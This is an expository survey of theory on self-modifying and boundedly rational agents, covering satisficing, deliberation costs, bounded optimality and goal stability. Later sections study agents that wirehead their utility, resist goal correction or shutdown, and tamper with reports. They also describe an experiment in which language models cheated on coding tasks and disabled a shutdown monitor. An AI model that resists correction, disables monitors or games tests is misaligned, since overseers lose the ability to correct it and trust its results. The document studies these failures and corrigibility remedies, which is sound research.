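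For a satisficer, a change is a gain only if it turns an "inadequate" result into an "adequate" one, to use the terms Tash (1994) applies to Simon's approach in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*. In the original ten-step example at $\gamma=0.995$, staying is worth 100 and changing is worth 104.6, so the change is a gain if the aspiration level is 103. If the level is 100, both options are adequate, and the rule doesn't favour either unless the modeller adds a preference for staying unchanged. Without that preference, a satisfied agent could accept a change that lowered its value, as long as the result stayed adequate.

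If the change has a 1% chance of permanently breaking the agent, it is worth 103.6 on average, which meets a level of 103. But Simon's satisficer would reject it, because one possible outcome is a broken agent.

Gershman's agent measures the gain from a change as the value it gets minus the value it expected. If it expects 100 and gets 104.6, the change scores 4.6. If it correctly predicts the improvement, the change scores 0, so an agent that seeks only positive surprise has no reason to make a change whose results it already knows. Under his mixed rule, a fully predicted improvement still counts.

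An information-seeking agent cannot gain more bits than it has left to learn. If all it doesn't know is which of two colours a sign is, a new sensor can give it at most one bit, however long the sensor lasts. The sensor is therefore not worth adding if its cost is more than one bit.

When an agent's preferences are incomplete, the rule may not determine whether to accept a modification, even if the agent knows every outcome. Suppose the planner from the earlier example now scores 5 for cheapness and 5 for safety, and a rewrite would raise cheapness to 8 and lower safety to 4. Before costs, the rewrite gains 0.6 if cheapness has a weight of 0.4, and 1.4 if it has a weight of 0.6. If the cost is the same at every weight, the planner should accept the rewrite when the cost is below 0.6 and refuse it when the cost is above 1.4. When the cost is between those figures, the rewrite is a net gain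 at some permitted weights and a net loss at others.

One reason Hibbard gives for using utility functions is that incomplete preferences don't always determine a best option. A modeller can instead have the planner stay unchanged whenever the rule doesn't settle whether to modify it. The planner may then miss a worthwhile series of rewrites, just as it could miss a gain from a series of trades, unless it compares whole sequences as the Caprice Rule requires.

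## Counting the cost of deciding

To use the acceptance rule, an agent must estimate what its successor would be worth, which takes time and computing power. Working out whether the estimate is worth producing also takes resources, and so does working out whether to work that out. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) begins with an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which someone bets on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory requires the bettor to calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox.

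### How each level can change the answer

Suppose a rewrite is equally likely to raise or lower an agent's value by 10. Accepting it untested is worth 0 on average. A simulation would reveal whether the rewrite is good, and the agent would then accept only a good one, so simulating is worth 5 on average before costs. But the agent doesn't know whether the simulation will cost 2 or 10. If these are equally likely, the average cost is 6, and the agent should not simulate.

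Now suppose the agent can learn the simulation's cost by inspecting its code, which costs 0.5. If the simulation costs 2, the agent runs it and gains 3. If it costs 10, the agent stops. The two costs are equally likely, so inspecting first is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 = 1, and the agent should inspect. The agent may also be unsure how much the inspection will cost, and a further check could reverse the answer again.

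Like Hay and colleagues' limit on testing, the value of perfect information (here 5) caps what the agent should spend on average across all the levels, but it doesn't determine when the agent should stop.

### Why economists stop after one step

Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, writes $P$ for the original problem and $F$ for the operation that adds the cost of solving a problem to the problem itself. In the example, $P$ is which program to run, $F(P)$ is whether to simulate first, and $F(F(P))$ is whether to inspect the simulation's code. Most economic models cover only $P$, and a few cover $F(P)$. Conlisk thinks it is sensible to stop at $F(P)$, at least initially, because further levels seem "overly convoluted" as questions about behaviour. The regress may also discourage economists from modelling decision costs at all. The blog post *Cognitive Economics* suggests that many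 more papers in applied theory would include these costs if there were no regress.

Models of $F(P)$ often assume that the agent deliberates for the best length of time, which the economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt called "optimal imperfection". Suppose an agent's default choice is worth 8 less than the best choice, and each round of deliberation halves this shortfall but costs 1.5. The shortfall plus the total cost is 8 with no deliberation, 5.5 after one round, 5 after two and 5.5 after three. The agent should therefore stop after two rounds, although its choice is still worth 2 less than the best.

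To find that stopping point, the agent must know how fast deliberation reduces the shortfall. Conlisk asks why an agent that can't solve $P$ would be able to solve $F(P)$, which is often harder. One defence is that an agent facing many similar problems might learn the right amount of deliberation by trial and error, but only if that amount stays the same. For a self-improving agent it may not, because a modification can change how quickly the agent deliberates. Conlisk concludes that a modeller may have to defend optimal imperfection as merely a convenient compromise.

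### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman tries to show that the assumption is consistent. His agent can take $100 or a payment that is nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent knows the rule but not the payment. To predict its choice, the modeller has to describe what the agent thinks the payment might be, and include any ways of finding out among its options. The agent may be uncertain about these options too, and may be able to reduce that uncertainty by, for example, buying a book of algorithms.

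Let $D(O)$ be the agent's options once the modeller has added every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about the options in $O$. Lipman looks for a fixed point, a set with $O=D(O)$, where another level would add nothing. An infinite list of levels (first, second, third and so on) may not reach a fixed point, because a procedure can use computations from every level and so belong to none of them. Lipman proves that the construction does reach one if it continues beyond that list, assuming some limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of its uncertainty the agent can investigate in one computation.

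The modeller carries out this construction, so the agent only has to pick the option that looks best to it. A modeller can therefore assume, without contradiction, that an agent with limited rationality chooses the best decision procedure, where "best" means best according to the agent's initial perceptions. Those perceptions may be badly wrong. An agent that underestimates the benefit of inspecting code may never inspect any, and its choice would still count as optimal.

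The proof does not show how to construct the fixed point or how an agent would form its perceptions from the facts. Lipman also notes that no procedure can resolve uncertainty about itself, so the agent always remains uncertain about something. Conlisk doubts that any real decision maker faces the problem at the end of such a regress. The result shows that the modeller's assumption is consistent, but a designer still needs a method that a machine can follow.

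### Judging the whole program

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, evaluate whole programs instead of individual decisions. For a machine $M$ that can run the programs in $\mathcal{L}_M$, a bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

where $V$ is the average utility that program $l$ earns on $M$ across a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$. The score already includes the cost of deliberation. For example, a chess program that would eventually find the best move scores badly if its clock runs out first.

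This ends the regress for the agent, but the designer still faces a hard search. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, and Russell and Subramanian do not claim to know which one plays chess best. They prove their results for simpler machines, such as a mail sorter that reads each letter's postcode and sends the letter to a bin.

The sorter can run several neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. It has to act before the next letter arrives, but it doesn't know when that will be. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time within ten seconds. A quick network takes one second and is right 40% of the time, and a slow one takes five seconds and is right 80% of the time. The sorter acts on the latest answer it has, or rejects the letter if it has none. A correct delivery scores 1 and a rejection scores 0.

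| Program | Score if a misdelivery counts 0 | Score if a misdelivery counts −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Quick network only | 0.36 | −0.18 |
| Slow network only | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Deliberate for one second, then quick, then slow | 0.44 | 0.08 |

If misdeliveries score 0, the best program runs the quick network first as insurance. If the sorter spends a second deciding which networks to run and then runs the same sequence, its score drops by 0.08.

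Russell and Subramanian simulated a letter sorter with 40 networks. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks performed about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the gaps between letters became less predictable. They also show that the designer can use learned estimates of each network's quality. If each estimate is within 0.01 of the truth, and each learned network is within 0.02 of the best network of the same speed, the resulting program is within 0.04 of the optimum.

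Exact bounded optimality may be too strict for general results, so they also define an asymptotic form. A program $l$ has this property if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every level of complexity $n>n_0$,

$$V^*(l,kM,n,\mathbf{E})\ge V^*(l',M,n,\mathbf{E})$$

Here $V^*$ is a program's lowest score in any environment of complexity $n$, and $kM$ is the same machine made $k$ times faster or given $k$ times the memory. A fixed improvement in hardware therefore lets $l$ match any rival's worst-case score in sufficiently complex environments.

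One use of this definition is to construct a "universal" program that needs no information about likely deadlines. It runs the best program for a short deadline, then the best for a deadline twice as long, and keeps doubling the deadline. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three procedures of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take two, five and seven seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time within ten seconds, an optimal program runs the first two, reaching 0.2 after two seconds and 0.5 after seven. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program reaches 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds.

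The extra speed makes up for not knowing the deadline. The universal program still needs a signal that time is up. If each second of delay instead lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount, the program needs an aspiration level at which to stop, and someone has to work out that level.

A bounded-optimal program could also modify itself. Russell and Subramanian suggest that if a learning agent's program is too small for everything the agent needs, the program may have to adapt to a shorter horizon and rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete. Hibbard's agent has no such reason to change because its resources are unlimited.

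### Bounded optimality without a utility function

Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as a standard that the designer sets outside the agent, which need not represent it. A mail sorter that runs two networks in a fixed order has no goal of its own, but a postal service can still use the utility function to compare it with other programs.

Without a utility function, there is no best program. In the table, the best program is "quick, then slow" if a misdelivery counts 0 and "slow network only" if it counts −1, even though the machine, the networks and the letters are the same in both cases.

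The rule that can replace maximization depends on the sense in which the agent lacks a fixed goal. If every outcome has the same value, all programs tie, including one that deliberates forever, because wasted time doesn't lower the score. If both scoring rules are candidates and nobody can rank them, the designer can discard any program that another program beats under both rules. That leaves "slow network only" and "quick, then slow". If the designer gives the two rules equal weight, as a value learner might, "slow network only" scores 0.35 and "quick, then slow" scores 0.33. A satisficing designer who needs 0.4 under the first rule could accept any program except the quick network alone.

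An agent's higher-order objective could also serve as the utility function. The search might then select a program that games this objective, as Gershman's agent could game its own by resetting its expectations.

### Putting a price on information

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start from an agent's default behaviour and charge it for departing from that behaviour. The agent has default probabilities $p_0(x)$ for its options $x$, and its final probabilities $p(x)$ maximise

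$$\mathbb{E}_p[U]-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $p$ is from $p_0$, and $1/\beta$ is its price. The solution is

$$p(x)=\frac{p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{\sum_{x'}p_0(x')\,e^{\beta U(x')}}$$

As $\beta$ grows, the agent approaches a maximiser. At $\beta=0$, it follows its default.

Suppose the agent modifies itself with probability 0.1 by default, and a modification gains 1 while staying unchanged gains 0. Its final probability of modifying is $0.1e^{\beta}/(0.1e^{\beta}+0.9)$, which is 0.23 at $\beta=1$ and 0.94 at $\beta=5$. The expected gain minus the price of information is:

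| Probability of modifying | Net gain at $\beta=1$ | Net gain at $\beta=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 0.94 | −1.0 | 0.55 |
| 1 | −1.3 | 0.54 |

At $\beta=1$, modifying for certain incurs a penalty of 2.3, more than twice the gain. If the modification caused a loss of 1 instead, the agent would still mistakenly make it 3.9% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 0.07% at $\beta=5$.

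Ortega and Braun recognise that an agent that solved this problem explicitly would restart the regress, so they require that the agent be unable to reason about its own limits. It samples options at random, keeps the best one so far, and stops when its resources run out. An observer then uses the formula to describe the result. In the example, an agent that samples from its default modifies itself with probability $1-0.9^m$ after $m$ draws. This probability reaches 0.23 after between two and three draws, and 0.94 after about 27. So $\beta$ rises with the number of draws, but not in proportion to it.

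Their own example weakens this answer. They describe a decision maker who stops drawing numbered balls from an urn when he feels that continuing isn't worth the effort. That feeling is a judgement about the value of more deliberation, so it needs an explanation too. Fixing the number of draws in advance avoids the problem, but someone has to choose that number.

The modeller sets the standard by choosing $U$, $p_0$ and $\beta$. If $U$ is constant, the formula gives $p=p_0$ at every $\beta$, so an agent with no goal follows its default however much it can compute. The indifferent program that chose evenly between staying unchanged and nine rewrites is an example, with a default probability of 0.1 for each option. The formula still predicts what such an agent does, which bounded optimality does not, but the prediction comes entirely from the default.

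An agent with a goal can gain by changing $\beta$ or $p_0$. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 5 increases the agent's best net gain from 0.16 to 0.55. Keeping $\beta$ at 1 but raising the default probability of modifying to 0.5 increases the net gain to 0.62, so here a better default helps more than the extra computing power.

### Learning which deliberations pay

An agent can also learn from experience which kinds of deliberation are worthwhile. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, study agents that face a long sequence of decisions. In each round $t$, the agent makes a choice, estimates its reward as $\hat r_t$, and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends a choice and promises a reward $m_t$. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

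1. It does not overestimate its rewards in the long run. The average of $\hat r_t-r_t$ has a limit of at most 0, or at least stays below any positive number from some round on.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have evidence against it. The agent tests the hypothesis by following its recommendations in some rounds, and the total of $r_t-m_t$ over those tests must fall without limit.

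Suppose an agent has to decide how thoroughly to test each proposed rewrite, and its reward already accounts for the time spent. One hypothesis recommends a full simulation every time and promises a reward of 0.7, but its tests yield 0.55 on average. Each test lowers its record by an average of 0.15, to about −15 after 100 tests, so the agent can keep rejecting it. Another hypothesis recommends simulating only large rewrites and promises 0.6. Its tests yield 0.62 on average, so its record rises. The agent can then estimate its own reward at less than 0.6 only finitely many times. Since it also can't keep overestimating, it must eventually earn at least 0.6 on average.

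The agent never has to calculate the value of deliberating about deliberation, because it compares promises with results. Oesterheld and colleagues show that agents with limited computing power can meet both conditions. They also apply the theory to bets that pay the value of a distant binary digit of π, either 0 or 1. If the agent cannot predict such digits better than chance, it learns to value each bet at one half and to accept a guaranteed 0.6 instead, without calculating the digit.

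The guarantee holds only in the long run, so the agent may deliberate badly for a long time before then. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could specify how an agent should best spend, for example, ten hours of computing on any given problem.

Their approach also handles a difficulty that arises when an option's reward depends on the agent's own behaviour. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 if the agent's program would choose the first option and 0 otherwise. If the agent could foresee its choice, it would always have a reason to choose differently. A learner finds that the second option gives 0 whenever it is chosen, and settles on the first.

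Two features of the theory limit its use for self-modification. The agent learns to maximise only its immediate reward, so it would reject a change that brings no reward until ten steps later, unless the modeller credits the later reward to the original decision. The agent also needs repeated tests, but it cannot repeat a modification that permanently breaks it. It could run more tests if it kept a backup, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, or tried modifications on copies.

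In this theory, the standard is the reward that the environment supplies. If every choice earns 0.5, the agent learns to expect 0.5, and its choices can follow any pattern. If there are no rewards, there is no record by which to judge hypotheses. An agent that can edit its own rewards can make any kind of deliberation appear worthwhile.

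## Choosing whose standard judges the modified agent

If a change of goal is a gain by the new goal and a loss by the old one, the acceptance rule can't settle whether to make it until the modeller decides which goal supplies the values, and whether the agent foresees that its successor will behave differently. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that differ on these points:

- The hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
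- The ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts that its present policy will go on choosing its actions, whatever it installs.
- The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that each successor will follow its own policy.

If $u_t$ is the utility function at step $t$, the three values are

$$V^{\text{he}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}u_{t+k+1}(h_{t+k+1})\right]$$

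$$V^{\text{ig}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}u_{t}(h_{t+k+1})\right]$$

$$V^{\text{re}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{succ}}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}u_{t}(h_{t+k+1})\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}$ averages over futures in which the present policy keeps choosing, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{succ}}$ over futures in which each successor chooses for itself.

Designers could build hedonistic or ignorant agents by accident. A reinforcement learner that optimises whatever utility function it has at each step is hedonistic. A designer who assumes that an agent's actions cannot affect the agent itself will typically produce an ignorant agent.

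### A hard goal and an easy one

Suppose the parcel robot has a batch of badly damaged parcels and sorts only a fraction 0.1 of them correctly at each step. With $\gamma=0.99$, sorting forever is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 by its present goal. The robot can replace this goal with one that scores every step as 1, whatever happens. It would then stop sorting, which is worth 0 by the present goal and 100 by the new one.

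| Agent | Value it gives to keeping its goal | Value it gives to switching | Choice | Result by the original goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 100 | Switches | 0 |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Either | 10 or 0 |
| Realistic | 10 | 0 | Keeps its goal | 10 |

The ignorant robot is indifferent between keeping and switching its goal because it expects to go on sorting either way. If it tosses a coin each time it faces this choice, its chance of keeping its goal through ten choices is about 1 in 1,000. A slight side effect would also break the tie. If the new goal used less memory, and the robot valued that saving at 0.1 under its present goal, it would switch for certain.

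### What the theorems establish

Everitt and colleagues prove that it is always optimal for a hedonistic agent to install a utility function that gives 1 to every history, because this achieves the maximum possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts how its successor will act. In their example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface, and a bug lets it type a command that sets its own utility to 1. It then has no need to play well. In the worst case, such an agent cares only about surviving to keep receiving that utility, but it might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down.

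The ignorant agent provably assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in what they install. An optimal ignorant agent may therefore install anything, including a policy that damages its own circuits.

If the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs chooses actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The proof works step by step. If a proposed successor would do worse than the original policy after some percept, installing it has a lower value than keeping the original, because the agent gives every percept some probability. An optimal agent therefore doesn't install it. This means the designer needn't add a penalty for self-modification, which might also discourage useful changes.

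This theorem is stronger than Hibbard's earlier result, which relied on the agent changing its policy only for a strict improvement. A realistic agent can break ties in any way, because any successor that ties with the original does equally well by the original goal. But the theorem covers only situations that the agent reaches, and it assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do and chooses perfectly. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess player tampering with the chess program to make it report false wins, which changes what the agent observes but not its utility function.

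"Harmless" here means harmless by the original utility function. If that function is wrong, the realistic agent tries to keep it from being corrected. The parcel robot would give up almost 10 in value to stop its owner from installing a better goal that scored 0 by the robot's present goal.

An agent that judges changes by its present goal may also refuse to learn what its goal should be. Suppose the household robot's goal is speed, but it will switch to quiet if the owner asks. By the standard of speed, the fast program scores 0.8 and the quiet program scores 0. If the owner is equally likely to ask for either, listening to the owner has an expected score of 0.4, while ignoring the owner scores 0.8. The value learner described earlier avoids this problem because its single utility function averages over both possibilities. Everitt and colleagues add that a realistic agent may remove its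 own tendency to explore, since exploring usually lowers the value it expects.

### Judging changes without a fixed utility function

An agent without a fixed utility function can still judge each modification by its current goal. The realistic formula allows this because it uses $u_t$. If something outside the agent's control then changes its goal, the agent judges later modifications by the new one. The robot that refused to give up sorting on Monday might have the easy goal on Tuesday and refuse to give that up.

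The modeller can instead use a higher-order objective, but the result depends on what the objective measures. Gershman's mixed rule can favour a goal that every state satisfies. It shares the hedonistic agent's weakness because it scores each goal by that goal's own standard. An objective that measured both options by the number of correctly sorted parcels would favour keeping the present goal. A realistic agent would then protect that objective as it would an ordinary utility function, so the theorem would still apply, but to the higher-order objective.

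A third approach is to limit how the goal may change, without deciding which goal is better. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes "metagoals" that an agent pursues alongside its ordinary goals. They need a measure $d$ of the distance between two goals. If $G_n$ is the agent's goal in period $n$, the metagoal for stability is

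$$d(G_{n+1},G_n)<c\,d(G_n,G_{n-1}),\qquad c<1$$

so each change must be smaller than the last. If the first change has size 1 and $c$ is 0.5, the goal can never move more than 2 from where it started. If $c$ is 0.9, it can move up to 10. The metagoal therefore offers little protection against a large first change.

For agents whose goals should keep developing, Goertzel proposes a different limit, $d(G_{n+1},G_n)\le k$, which restricts how far the goal can move in each period but not how far it can move in total. If the easy goal is at a distance of 5 from sorting and $k$ is 1, the robot can't switch in one period but can in five, and a hedonistic robot would. The limit also doesn't rank the permitted changes, so the robot still needs a standard for choosing among them.

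Goertzel considers whether the agent should also be able to change the metagoal. In his simplest version, it can't. In a more flexible version, it can, but changes to the metagoal must also shrink. The most flexible version applies the same requirement to changes to the distance measure, and the agent uses the current measure to evaluate its replacement. Goertzel prefers metagoals to locked code because he expects a capable system to work around any locked part or persuade someone to unlock it. The same objection seems to apply to his simplest version, since it locks the metagoal.

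He expects random disturbances to keep the changes from shrinking to zero. If each change would otherwise be half the last, but disturbances add 0.1 every period, the changes settle at 0.2. Small changes like these could still move the goal far from where it started if they tended in the same direction.

Goertzel only sketches his proofs, and one step in the argument for stability doesn't follow. He argues that systems pursuing the metagoal will become more alike and approach a single long-run pattern of behaviour. But the metagoal depends only on how a system compares with its own past. Suppose one system's goal moves from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 on some scale, while another's moves from 10 to 11, 11.5 and 11.75. If both keep halving their changes, each goal settles, but the two stay 10 apart because they started 10 apart.

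Goertzel acknowledges that his argument could fail because there may be several stable outcomes, the agent may put too little effort into the metagoal, rare shocks may outweigh the metagoal's effect, or the distance measure may miss something important. The last problem seems the most serious for a modeller. If $d$ compares only the wording of two goals, "sort every parcel" and "sort no parcel" are close together.

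### A goal that accepts updates

The realistic agent resists correction because it foresees that a new goal would lead it to act differently. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper first posted in October 2025, removes this incentive by changing the reward. A "corrigible" goal, in its terms, gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates that arrive through designated channels. The method converts an ordinary goal $G$ into a corrigible one:

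1. Let the agent refuse any update at no cost. Each action $a$ then has two versions, $a_0$ (refuse) and $a_1$ (accept).
2. Estimate $Q_G(s,a_0)$, the value by the original goal of taking the action in situation $s$ while refusing updates, assuming that the agent goes on pursuing $G$.
3. Pay the agent this amount for either version, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if it accepts updates.
4. Pay as soon as the agent chooses, before the action takes effect, and set the discount factor to 0, so that the agent considers only this payment.

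The new reward is

$$R(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\times\mathbf{1}[i=1]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses.

Hudson illustrates this with a robot that has to cross a tile where it may receive a request to shut down. It can first make a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 by the direct route and 9 with the detour, and a robot that takes the direct route has a 50% chance of receiving a request. With $\delta=0.5$, the values are:

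| Action | Value by the original goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept requests | 5 | 10.5 |
| Press the button, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button, accept requests | 9 | 9.5 |

Under the original goal, the robot does better by refusing. If the designer only forbids refusal, the robot presses the button, because 9 is more than 5. If the designer adds a large reward for shutting down, the robot may go back and forth over the tile until a request arrives. Under the new reward, it takes the direct route and accepts any request. It gains nothing by causing a request, because the bonus is for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one comes.

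Hudson's design resembles a deliberate and limited form of the ignorant agent's mistake. The agent values its actions as though no designated update could change its goal. It still accounts for other changes, so it has reason to resist tampering through an unauthorised channel. The bonus also gives it a definite reason to accept a designated update, whereas the ignorant agent is indifferent between keeping and changing its goal.

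Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible whenever the original goal places no value on which goal the agent has. If the environment also responds to the agent's actions in the same way whichever goal the agent has, then the agent does as well by the original goal as an unmodified agent would, up to the first update request. The agent has no incentive to tamper with its goal or with the estimates behind its reward, because it has already received the reward by the time any tampering takes effect.

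This approach has gaps, some of which Hudson acknowledges. The reward doesn't discourage an action that happens to block updates without a penalty, so designers must ensure that blocking them carries at least a small one. An extension penalises creating successors that resist updates, but it assumes a known list of the actions that create them. An agent that accepts updates also won't necessarily seek them. With this version of the speed goal, the household robot would accept a message that changed its goal to quiet, but it wouldn't spend time asking which goal the owner preferred.

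Hudson trained agents in a small simulated world with 64 different random starts. When both of the world's shutdown tiles were active, the transformed agents accepted a designated shutdown in 89% of tests, close to the 90% chance of receiving a request. Ordinary agents did so in 6%. In another test, the three language models tried coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, and learned that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. They disabled the monitor 73% of the time when Hudson told them they could, but only 1% of the time when the prompt also gave them the transformed goal.

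The language models still cheated about 92% of the time, as expected, because the method leaves the original goal of passing the tests in place. These results are weaker evidence than the simulation because Hudson did not train the models to have such a goal, so they show only that the models can follow a description of one.

### Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goal

Bostrom and Omohundro argue that most agents have an instrumental reason to protect their terminal goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires them to do so. The usual definition, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), is that a person is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends.

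Suppose the parcel robot drops its sorting goal on Monday night and sorts nothing on Tuesday. On Monday it hasn't yet failed to sort Tuesday's parcels, and by the time it fails to sort them on Tuesday, sorting is no longer its goal. Southan and colleagues conclude that the robot never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time. They grant that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. They claim that dropping the goal breaks no rule of instrumental rationality, but they don't predict that agents will drop their goals.

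Critics argue that the robot errs on Monday night, when it decides to give up its goal. It still has the goal then, and it knows that it won't sort Tuesday's parcels unless it keeps that goal. Keeping the goal is therefore a necessary means to an end the robot has at that moment. Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that an agent may set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when the failure comes. The critics reply that an agent is irrational if it neglects the means to its end, regardless of when the failure happens.

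The two sides seem to define a goal differently. In the formal model, having a utility function includes scoring every future by it, even one in which the agent has another goal. A realistic agent therefore compares 10 with 0 and keeps its goal. Southan and colleagues' argument needs a weaker definition, under which an agent can have a goal without ranking futures in which it has given that goal up. If an agent only avoids failing at goals it has at the time, both keeping and dropping the goal can produce zero failures, so it may do either. Such an agent isn't hedonistic, because it gains nothing from making its goal easier.

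*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* also sets aside reasons to keep a goal that don't come from instrumental rationality. It separates "means-rationality" from "ends-rationality", which is choosing one's ends for reasons. For example, an agent that believed murder was wrong might refuse to become a murderer because of that belief.

The critics have to assume that the agent foresees the effect of the change and cares enough about the future. The parcel robot that earns 0.1 a step would give up its goal only for an immediate value above 9.9 at $\gamma=0.99$, but for anything above 0.1 at $\gamma=0.5$. The critics must also assume that keeping the goal is the best way to achieve it, which is false if, for example, others will help the agent only after it adopts a different goal. Under those assumptions, they are right about how a goal-directed agent would choose. Gallow's *Instrumental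 Convergence?* likewise finds a bias towards keeping one's desires, even when those desires are picked at random. Southan and colleagues may still be right that the definition of instrumental rationality alone doesn't settle the matter.

### Why an agent would come to have a fixed goal

Even if an agent would protect a fixed goal, that doesn't explain how it came to have one. People reason and plan well in many fields without one permanent goal governing all they do, and they often welcome changes in what they want. General abilities can serve many goals, so an agent's competence doesn't show that it has a fixed one.

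One answer is that agents with unstable goals tend to make their goals stable. Suppose the robot's goal alternates each day between sorting parcels and tidying the warehouse, so that each goal gets five days' work over ten days. On a sorting day, the robot could make sorting its permanent goal and spend all ten days on it. On a tidying day, it has the same reason to make tidying permanent. The robot therefore has a reason to fix its goal on either kind of day, although the goal it would fix depends on the day.

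If the robot can undo each day what it fixed the day before, and doing so takes a fifth of its time, each of its two goals gets only four days' work out of ten. A permanent compromise that divides the time equally gives each goal five days, so the robot has a reason to adopt it whichever goal it has that day.

This argument holds only if each temporary goal concerns what happens after the robot stops pursuing it. If the sorting goal covers only today's parcels, the robot has no reason to preserve it for tomorrow. The robot must also foresee that its goals will alternate and be able to make a change that its later self can't easily reverse.

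Making the goal permanent must also gain the robot more than it loses by spending time on it. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step under its present goal, but at each step the goal has a 1% chance of changing into one that is worthless by the present goal's standard. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, leaving itself alone is worth about 50 to the robot by that standard. Spending ten steps making the goal permanent is worth about 90, assuming the robot earns nothing during those steps and the goal doesn't change. At $\gamma=0.9$, the values are 9.2 for leaving itself alone and 3.5 for making the goal permanent, so a less patient robot should let its goal drift.

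A different argument for fixed goals is based on selection. If stable goals make a system better at steering events, training or competition may favour systems that have them, even if no system fixes its own goal on purpose. This argument needs evidence that the training process rewards long-term influence. A process that rewards only success at short tasks might produce a system with different goals in different situations.

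An agent may also have reason to add goals. Suppose the household robot cares about speed and quiet, and its owner brings home a dog. The robot's goals may rank many ways of treating the dog equally. It could adopt the dog's welfare as a new goal, with its original goals taking priority in any conflict. The realistic agent's theorem permits this change because the robot does just as well by its original goals. An agent can therefore protect its values and still acquire new ones where those values leave a choice open.

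## Testing whether a proposed modification is an improvement

An agent with a standard for improvement still has to find out whether a proposed change meets it. It can require a proof, check whether earlier changes led to more reward, or try the change on a sample of tasks. Stricter tests let through fewer harmful changes but also reject more useful ones.

### Demanding a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives the machine an initial program with two parts. One part deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs about the machine itself. It starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the environment as far as the designer knows it, the cost of each operation and the utility function $u$. The machine may install a rewrite only after it proves a "target theorem":

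$$u(\text{switch at time }t_1)>u(\text{do not switch at time }t_1)$$

The time $t_1$ lies slightly in the future because checking a proof takes time. If the check finishes too late, the machine cannot use the theorem.

The search runs short programs that write proofs and divides its time among them much as PowerPlay does among its candidates. For example, a program with a prior probability of 1/8 gets one step in round three, two in round four and 128 in round ten.

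In the target theorem, "do not switch" means that the machine keeps searching, so it has to compare each rewrite with whatever it might find later. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left and gets a reward of 0.5 per step. It has found a rewrite that would get 0.6 per step, and 100 steps from now it will find one that would get 0.7. Installing either rewrite takes ten steps, during which the machine gets no reward.

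| Choice | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Keep the old program and stop searching | 500 |
| Install the first rewrite and stop searching | 594 |
| Wait for the second rewrite | 673 |
| Install the first rewrite, keep searching, then install the second | 677 |

If the first rewrite deletes the proof search, the machine cannot prove the target theorem, because 594 is less than 673. If the rewrite leaves the search running, the theorem is true and the machine can install the rewrite as soon as it finds a proof.

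Schmidhuber calls any rewrite that passes this test "globally optimal". The comparison covers only what the current search would find with the machine's resources, so there may be a much better program that the search would never reach. The machine only has to prove which total is larger, without calculating either one. This can be easy, for example when a rewrite takes little time to install and doubles the speed of a subroutine that the machine will use for as long as it runs.

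If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. Even with true axioms, it has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove. Gödel showed that every consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. A real machine will also run out of time or memory for long proofs.

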